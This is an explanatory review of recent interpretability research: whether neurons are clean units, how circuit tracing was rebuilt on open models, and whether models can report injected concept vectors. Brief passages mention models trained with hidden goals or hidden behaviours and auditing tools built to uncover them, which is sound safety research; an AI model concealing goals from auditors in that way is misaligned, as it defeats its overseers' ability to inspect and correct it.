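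A second objection is that a vector's meaning changes between layers, so neurons in different layers cannot be compared. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The remaining objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. The researchers partly confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers consider such facts distributed but still readable.

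Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and readings with the lens. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

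These results support using neurons as practical tools, especially since neurons need no extra training or labels. But they don't show that neurons are clean, because a neuron can work well as a detector even if it also responds to a few unrelated concepts, and the selection procedure picked good neurons instead of sampling typical ones.

### Goodfire's test on one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, is the technical companion to the October essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many groups of neurons called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the others stay inactive. Each layer also has a shared expert that is always on.

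The team first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. In each layer and for each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8 per cent, and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the loss started at a hypothetical 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would fall by between 5 and 6 per cent. This average could hide severe damage on a few tokens.

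They then traced which earlier parts of the model drove each strong activation and which later parts used the neuron's output. They grouped activations with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare tornado mode.

Tigges and colleagues deliberately ask what a neuron computes rather than whether it has one meaning. They point out that the label "monosemantic" can depend on what counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may have the same function. They treat similarity of meaning as secondary and acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. This position is more careful than the word "clean" suggests, but it does not settle how finely to divide a neuron's firings into modes. For example, two firings of L28 n2760 have the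 same effect on the output but different causes, so whether they belong to one mode or two depends on how much weight the grouping gives to causes and to effects.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
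- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token from the description. For strong activations, these predictions repaired 73 per cent of the damage from deleting the neuron, as a share of the most that the team thought could be repaired.
- **Writing.** Using the description, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

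The detection test is fairly easy. A judge who knows only that a neuron is related to ships could pick out a passage about the Titanic from random passages, even if the description were wrong about which ships matter. Simulation is more demanding because the description has to predict when the neuron fires and how strongly. But Tigges and colleagues report that they can describe weaker firings less precisely. They defend the focus on strong firings by arguing that most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the model occurs above the 97th percentile of its activations or below the 3rd.

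### A transfer test on 23 models

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a group called InnerAtom extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, in which all neurons are available for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

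In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number of neurons needed nevertheless rose in every family:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
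| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed grows about 20-fold because the total grows 36-fold. Goodfire's finding that models can do without most of their neurons on a given token therefore holds for Gemma 3 too, although every Gemma 3 model needed a much larger share than 7.8 per cent. The falling share does not necessarily make larger models easier to understand. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, a complete account of one predicted token in the largest Gemma 3 model would involve 286,000 neurons. Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron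 Basis* found neurons to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

InnerAtom also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's own model. Goodfire had left the shared expert untouched and out of the count. Once those neurons are included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, more than twice the published 7.8 per cent. The new figure fits a shared expert of about 512 neurons in each layer, since

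(320 + 512) ÷ (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18 per cent.

Both percentages describe the same intervention and differ only in what is counted. A third figure, 12 per cent, comes from a different procedure: InnerAtom ranked the shared expert's neurons together with the others and kept the strongest overall. Goodfire's abstract specifies "MoE neuron activations", but a reader who remembers only that the model can do without 92 per cent of its neurons will overestimate the model's sparsity.

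An expert's neurons look unusually selective, meaning their strongest activations occur on few distinct tokens, but only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, InnerAtom ignored the router's choices and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard way to cluster vectors, and the neurons looked almost as selective. A neuron can apparently seem selective just because researchers test it on a narrow range of tokens. InnerAtom has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may not carry over.

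The title of InnerAtom's post claims more than its experiments show. They measure how many neurons a model needs, not how many meanings each neuron has. A model could need very few neurons at a time even if each had ten meanings, or need most of them even if each had only one. The group describes its test as one of cleanness "with respect to the sparsity definition", which is accurate, but Cammarata meant something else by the word. The group has promised a labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim itself.

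### The critics

The October essay drew strong reactions before any of the technical papers appeared. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises three objections from MIT Technology Review's report. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook for interpretability.

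Potts's objection was fair, since Cammarata himself subtitles his essay a working hypothesis. Goodfire's November paper answers part of the objection with interventions and predictions, at least for one model. Hilton's figure does not contradict the 90 per cent, because someone might name the main job of nearly every neuron and still understand very little of how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. But a percentage of "inner workings" needs a unit, and without one nobody can check either 0.01 per cent or 90 per cent. Nanda's view is a judgement about importance, which new measurements may change but cannot refute.

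Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the news was limited and not a complete solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. This answers Hilton in part, because most of the unexplained computation would be in those combinations.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a further objection, about the texts on which researchers test neurons. It notes that interpretability matters most for unexpected behaviour, so an explanation has to hold on unfamiliar inputs. The post proposes tests on gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt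 does. Goodfire's detection score, measured against random text, does not show that its descriptions meet this standard.

### What an experiment could settle

Several of the disputed questions are about facts, and researchers can answer them with open models:

| Question | A test that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did InceptionV1 store a car feature in its dog neurons for later use? | Trace whether any later neuron reads that combination |
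| Do neurons group related things more often than chance would? | Have raters compare real groupings with random ones, without knowing which is which |
| Does the router make neurons in Goodfire's model look selective? | Repeat InnerAtom's grouping check on that model |
| Do descriptions of neurons hold on unusual text? | Repeat the simulation test on the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists |

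The four tests would not resolve every disagreement. Researchers would still have to choose whether to count neurons or poles, whether weak activations matter, whether to judge a neuron by its causes or its effects, and whether 7.8 or 18 per cent better summarises the same intervention. They cannot settle these choices by collecting more data, but they can by stating what the work is for. For example, someone building an alarm for dangerous text should consider every input that makes a neuron fire, even weakly if that could trigger the alarm, while someone explaining one wrong answer can concentrate on what the neuron added to it.

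The same holds for InnerAtom's promised labelling study. A figure well below 90 per cent would count against Cammarata's estimate only if the group also labelled poles separately, treated weak activations as he did, and agreed with him on how to count cases such as closely related idioms in two languages, which he says could count as one thing or two.

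## Circuit tracing: a method from a closed model rebuilt in the open

Some of the field's best-known findings are about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot download it and measure it again, as anyone can with the models in the dispute over neurons. Anthropic published the findings in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Haiku.

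Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model could instead have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data and skipped the first step.

### The replacement model

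The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Like other transcoders, it learns to predict what the neurons add to the residual stream, but each of its dictionary items reads the stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Let xₗ be the vector that the neurons of layer l read, and yₗ their combined output. The transcoder computes

aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

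Here aₗ lists the activations of the items that read at layer l, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. Each matrix D holds the directions that one layer's items write into another. Training makes ŷ close to y at every layer and penalises active items. Haiku's largest dictionary has 30 million items, of which 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. (Anthropic calls the items "features".)

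Replacing y with ŷ at every layer gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads but uses dictionary items instead of neurons. The copy is imperfect because an error at one layer changes the next layer's input. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test included only cases that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

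To study a single prompt, Ameisen's team build a "local" replacement model. They add an error term, y − ŷ, at every layer and token, and hold the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed at their values from the original model's run. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses, so the match is no evidence that the items are right. A dictionary of random directions would match just as exactly, with larger error terms.

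### The graph for one prompt

Once attention is fixed, the input to each item is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active items, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from item s to item t has the weight

A(s→t) = (activation of s) × w(s→t),

where w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of s adds to the input of t without passing through other items. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an item for saying "Austin" receives 4 from Texas items, 2 from items for naming a capital, 1 directly from Dallas items and 1 from error terms. Its input is 8, and half of that comes from Texas.

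Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Researchers then label the remaining nodes by reading passages that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

In the Dallas graph, Dallas items activate Texas items, and items for the word "capital" activate items for naming a capital. Both routes lead to items for saying "Austin". Lindsey's team conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps here but also uses a shortcut.

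The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas items weakened the Texas items but barely affected the items for naming a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the items for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals. When the team suppressed the Texas items in the Dallas prompt and activated California items taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". By Harding's misrepresentation criterion, this is evidence that the items represent the state.

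Some of the apparent confirmation is automatic because the team's interventions hold the earlier layers at set values, so effects on items in those layers must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

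Because the method fixes the attention weights, its graphs also do not show why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", and the older account of induction heads explains why the heads attend to it.

### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic published interactive graphs, with examples of public text that activate each item, but kept Haiku's weights, its training data and the dictionary private. Readers could dispute a label, but they could not try a new prompt or train a second dictionary from another seed to see whether the Texas items reappeared. They also could not recompute the estimate of a quarter, which depends on the team's judgement of what is satisfying.

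A re-run and a reimplementation both need the original model, so outsiders could attempt only a transfer test. That test could make the claim about Haiku more believable but could not confirm it.

The method itself was much easier to rebuild. Ameisen and colleagues published the equations, the pruning procedure, advice on training and the code for their graph viewer. They estimated that training a dictionary of two million items for Google's open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and that training one of five million items for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

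### The joint replication

In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released an open library for making attribution graphs (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). They worked with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models. In August, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a report that opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

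At least three implementations existed by then. The fellows' library, circuit-tracer, worked with Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B. It first used per-layer transcoders, whose items write only to their own layer, and later added cross-layer transcoders. EleutherAI wrote a separate library called Attribute, and Goodfire wrote its own code for GPT-2.

The Dallas result transferred. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, made a graph for Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of 2.5 million items and found a group for Texas. They then multiplied the activations of the Texas items by −4 and set the California items to ten times their value on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, while "Sacramento" rose from under 4 to 30 per cent and became the top answer. (The paper's text and its chart word the prompt differently, so anyone repeating the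 test should try both versions.)

*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows two further interventions on the Dallas graph. Suppressing the Texas step made the model output "Albany", the capital of New York, while suppressing the capital step made it output "Texas". These are the mistakes one would expect if the model first finds the state and then its capital.

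According to the joint report, the replications reproduced many of the original findings, although the mechanisms in small models were often less striking and the graphs had gaps and uninterpretable parts. Four teams also compared eleven transcoder designs by replacement score, the share of influence on the output from the prompt's tokens rather than from error terms. Cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones, as Anthropic had found, but not dramatically.

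Ameisen's team had reported significantly worse results when they did not shuffle the training tokens, but the joint report found that shuffling made training steadier and hardly changed the final result. This matters to small groups because shuffling a billion tokens' worth of activations from Llama 3.2 1B requires more than 130 terabytes of storage.

Researchers replicating the work also encountered limits of the method. Error terms often blocked the important paths. Each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Transcoders can also "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that models store numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs show many separate items that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus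 a number ending in 9.

Ameisen's team had also found such lookup items in Haiku, so the replication matched the original on this point. But both studies used transcoders, so a distortion that transcoders introduce would appear in both.

Some intermediate step is necessary whatever the dictionary. Suppose an item's input is one number that depends on x plus another that depends on y. Then

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

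If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed an item's threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must as well, so no single item of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. This explains why there is a step between reading the numbers and producing the sum, but not why that step should consist of separate table entries.

The replication was also not fully independent. Two of the four people who wrote the *circuit-tracer* paper, Lindsey and Ameisen, had worked on both original papers. Lin credits Anthropic with spending significant time helping other organisations implement the method properly. Such help prevents misunderstandings, but it leaves open whether they could have implemented the method from the published description alone.

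*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another open library for training cross-layer transcoders. An extension that also explains attention had no open reproduction in August 2025, but in 2026 Neuronpedia began to offer graphs with a form of attention tracing.

### A comparison with an earlier explanation

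GPT-2 small allowed a different kind of check, because researchers had already explained one of its abilities by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this ability to neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

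Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to the same model. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 items and made a graph for the 1711 prompt. They selected the items with the most influence on the ten most likely answers, then measured what each item did for other starting years.

Many of these items favoured later years, in broad agreement with the 2023 account, and the team found them without that study's laborious interventions. The details differed:

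- **Little dependence on the starting year.** The most influential item for the answer "18" favoured years after 12, and especially after 60, almost regardless of when the war began. It raised the score of 62 even for a war that began in 1790.
- **Narrow range.** One item had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11.
- **Other patterns.** One influential item favoured small numbers, which is usually the wrong direction. Another favoured even years after odd ones, and in ordinary text it responded just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

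The transcoder may have split a general mechanism into special cases, as it seems to do with addition. But Goodfire chose its items by their influence on a single prompt, the 1711 one, which favours items that specialise in years around 11. The 2023 study had combined results from many prompts. Goodfire suggests that doing the same might give a cleaner circuit, and without that test it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the transcoder. The earlier account is also an imperfect standard for comparison, since the published circuit for this task failed all three of the tests for an ideal circuit that Shi's team ran in 2024.

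### The same steps in plain neurons

If transcoders created the Texas step, it should disappear when researchers trace the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the five most likely next tokens. Like Anthropic, they held attention fixed for these estimates, but they needed no error terms because neurons are part of the model itself.

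For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The team picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, naming a capital and saying "Austin". These match the categories Lindsey's team used for Haiku. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the Texas group produced the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron from the group for naming a capital made the model answer with the state instead.

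Arora's team also explain why neurons had looked like poor units for circuits. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of a layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. In tests on subject–verb agreement, using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Arora's team object that Ameisen's team set the neurons' weaker activations to zero before comparing them with transcoders, and never traced the unmodified neurons. Ameisen's team had, however, predicted that graphs made from raw neurons would yield plenty of insights.

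The main finding, that a model can represent the state as a step toward naming its capital, therefore doesn't depend on transcoders. It holds in three models and with two kinds of unit. Arora's team changed both the model and the units, so their positive result is stronger evidence than if they had changed only one, though a negative result would have been hard to interpret.

The agreement between the six groups is less impressive than it looks, because the team already knew which categories to expect when they chose 23 of 257 neurons. According to the automatic descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Someone who had not seen the Haiku graph might have put both in the Texas group. The team also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. The interventions are better evidence, although the team chose the intervention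 strength separately for each group.

More detailed claims do depend on the units. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen's team used per-layer transcoders and found a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen items. The cross-layer version collapsed these into items at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the model builds up its representation of Copenhagen over several layers, the graph hides this. The number of steps in an attribution graph and the generality of its items therefore depend partly on the dictionary. On twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single item was active every time, and larger dictionaries tended to have more specific items.

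### Private weights and partial remedies

A company has commercial and security reasons to keep weights private. A competitor with the weights could offer the same model without paying to train it. Anyone with a copy could also train away its safeguards, and the company could neither recall the copy nor block the user. Publishing only the transcoder would not fully avoid these risks, because a good transcoder imitates all of a model's neurons and so is a partial copy. These reasons are stronger for a company's newest model than for one released in 2024, though old weights may still reveal design choices that the company uses.

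How much the closed weights limit outside researchers depends on the claim. They can use open models to test whether the method works, or whether language models can take an intermediate step without writing it down, but not to settle claims about Haiku in particular. For example, Lindsey's team found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme word before it starts the line, but they saw dictionary items for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the dictionary lacks the relevant items. Training another dictionary could help decide which, but only Anthropic can do that while the weights are closed.

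Secrecy matters most for safety claims about a commercial product, because people who rely on the product need to know about that model, not a similar one. There is a strong case for giving outsiders some form of access to the model behind such claims, though not necessarily for publishing its weights.

Open tools and dictionaries are the most developed remedy. Users had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides autoencoders and transcoders for the open Gemma 3 models, so outsiders can study the same features as the company's researchers. If they trained their own dictionaries, a different random seed could produce different features.

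Another remedy is to build an open stand-in for a private model. Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal for an auditing game, in which auditors tried to discover that goal. Anthropic also based one of its circuit-tracing case studies on this work. An open replication built on Llama 3.3 70B followed in December 2025. Its builders know which goal they trained into it, so they can check whether a tool finds that goal, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model. But a tool that succeeds on the stand-in could still fail on the original.

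Anthropic also brings in outside researchers through its fellowship programme, where Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, co-wrote circuit-tracer. However, that replication used open models, and because Anthropic selects its fellows, the programme does not open its models to every critic. As a modest further step, Anthropic could run a set of prompts chosen by outsiders on its private model and publish every graph, including the uninformative ones. Outsiders could then judge how often the method gives insight without Anthropic having to release any weights.

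## "Introspective awareness": a result that held on some models and not others

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tested whether Claude models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey added vectors to the models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed. Sometimes they said yes and named the concept that the vector represented. Researchers outside Anthropic don't have Claude's weights, so they have tested whether the result holds on other models. Their results conflict, even between two studies of the same open model.

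### The experiment

To get a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer just before the model answered "Tell me about bread." He then subtracted the average activations for other words. If v is the result, the injection changes the residual stream h at that layer to

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. This is ordinary steering, and Lindsey's new step was to ask the model about it. His prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

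Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four criteria for a model's description of its internal state:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality.** The influence does not pass through text that the model has already written. A model that notices it keeps mentioning bread, and concludes that someone has steered it, fails this criterion.
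- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers a fact about its state, such as the presence of a thought about bread, and does not just turn an urge to say "bread" into the word.

He acknowledges that the study does not directly demonstrate the last of these. His operational definition is a set of grading rules, which another Claude model applied to each answer. An answer passes if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept. In one failed answer, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, used the injected word "amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer.

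Lindsey tested nine commercial models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best of the many layers and injection strengths tested. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The other models succeeded less often, and the more capable ones were not consistently better. None of the nine models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants, gave many false alarms, and their success rate never exceeded their false-alarm rate.

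### Causal bypassing

A model's report about itself can be accurate without depending on what it describes. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have taught it the behaviour and the description separately. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

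They argued that injection largely avoids the problem for detection. A vector for bread is unrelated to the idea of an injection, so it has no obvious direct way to make a model say that it has received one. The problem remains for naming, because the vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway, and a model that says yes for any reason may go on to name the right concept. Naming is therefore weaker evidence than detection, although it looks more impressive.

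A commenter then pointed out a possible bypass for detection too. If the vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, the model may answer "yes" because that lets it mention bread. Morris and Plunkett conceded the point in a note added to their post. Lindsey responded by changing the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials, which answers that objection well. The same discussion produced a harder test, which would tell the model that any injected thought would be about one concept and then inject another. A model that had been answering "yes" only as a way to mention bread should then say no.

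Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply make the model more likely to say yes. At the strength used in the main experiment, injecting them during unrelated questions whose answer was no did not increase the number of yes answers. Random vectors led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in only 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much longer than the usual concept vectors.

### Two verdicts on Llama 3.1 405B

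In 2026 an independent researcher tried the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the largest open Llama model, with grading rules matched to Lindsey's. The researcher injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, about the same relative depth as the best layer in Claude. None of the 400 injection trials succeeded, and the 80 trials without an injection produced no false alarms. Trying layers 70, 90 and 100 and a finer range of strengths did not help. With weak injections, the model wrote coherent text that did not mention the concept, while with strong ones it named the concept amid nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that introspective awareness comes from Anthropic's particular training.

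Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got a different result from the same model. They injected 821 concepts at layers from 20 to 90. At layer 30, Llama claimed to detect an injection in 31.7 per cent of coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9 per cent. Detection fell to 4.3 per cent at layer 70, and correct naming fell to 0.7 per cent at layer 80. There were no false alarms in 50 control trials.

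The null result therefore comes from a part of the network where this model detects little. If the true success rate there were 0.7 per cent, 400 independent trials would all fail about 6 per cent of the time, since 0.993⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06. The rate under the strict criterion was probably lower still, because Lederman and Mahowald also accepted closely related words and did not require the model to claim detection first. The 400 failures are good evidence against a rate near 20 per cent for those two concepts at those settings, but they provide almost no evidence about layer 30.

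Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of the wrong guesses by their second model, Qwen3-235B, and was Llama's most common wrong guess too. If the models could read the content of an injection, their wrong guesses should resemble the injected concept. Lindsey had also noticed "apple" among the most common false alarms of one experimental version of Claude Opus 4. Stopping the injection before Qwen began its answer hardly changed detection, but for injections in later layers, it made Qwen name the right concept much less often. At those layers, much of the correct naming came from steering that continued during the answer, as one would expect from the bypassing objection.

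Even the evidence for detection was weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, a steered Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At a layer and strength where this was rare, it still claimed to feel hands 29 per cent of the time, and said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per cent of coherent answers. It detected its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real.

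In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers took the gap between the model's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence of "direct access" to its own states. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it also reported few injections in the early layers, and they lost confidence in the interpretation.

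### Shifts too small to see in the answers

A model that always answers no may still become slightly more likely to answer yes. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured the probability of a yes directly. They injected a vector only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then asked about it in the next turn. Any effect had to come from values the model had stored while reading the first turn.

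In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, a change too small to detect in a few hundred sampled answers. The team then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The signal was much stronger a few layers before the output and faded in the last two or three layers.

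The document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy, measured here as the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and of "no" without one, fell from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, largely because the model answered "yes" 97 per cent of the time without an injection. On Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy rose from 55 to 88.6 per cent. A transfer test with a single prompt can therefore fail because the prompt does not suit the new model.

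*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports an apparent accuracy of 97.3 per cent for injection at the very first layer, but attributes it to a push towards "yes" on every question. Control questions with obvious answers can seem unaffected by such a push, even when it explains the whole result. Before injection, the score for "yes" in that study was 3.96 below the score for "no", which makes the probability of "yes" about 2 per cent. If the injection added 3 to this difference on every question (an invented figure), the probability would rise to about 28 per cent. On a question with an obvious answer, where the difference might start at −10, the same push would raise the probability only from 0.005 to 0.09 per cent.

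Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' result is partly vulnerable to this problem. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on control questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, compared with 39.1 on the question about injection. As evidence against a general push toward "yes", random vectors of the same length raised its probability by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. In the models they tested, Lederman and Mahowald compared the ratio of "yes" to "no", which a uniform push would change equally on every question. Injection raised the ratio for the question about injection but generally not for ordinary questions. *Introspection or entropy?*, a separate re-test of open models, makes the same kind of comparison with factual questions and concludes that current open models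 fail the criteria of internality and metacognitive representation.

Pearson-Vogel's team also asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, and the model's internal values carried some information about the answer. With the explanatory document, those values indicated "programming" 99.7 per cent of the time when it was the right answer. But they also indicated "programming" 43 per cent of the time overall, and almost never indicated "bread". The team suggests calling what it measured "concept-specific intervention reporting", a clumsier but narrower term than "introspection".

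### A mechanism, and what it detects

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that detect injections. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not a fully independent replication, but the main model, Gemma 3 27B, is open. It detected about 39 per cent of injections at the setting the team used most, with no false alarms.

The team traced detection through dictionary items from Google DeepMind's public transcoders. Items called "gates" push the model towards its default answer, "no". A very large number of items in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", respond to injected vectors and turn the gates down. When the team reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The team also tested whether all successful vectors point towards "yes". If they did,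 a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection, but both did in 23.3 per cent of cases for vectors built from pairs of easily detected concepts.

However, a mechanism for detecting something unusual need not be specific to injections. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, much as Claude had. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt was unusual, and they could not separate the two cases even when "prompt manipulation" was an available answer. The near-absence of false alarms therefore depended on using ordinary prompts as controls.

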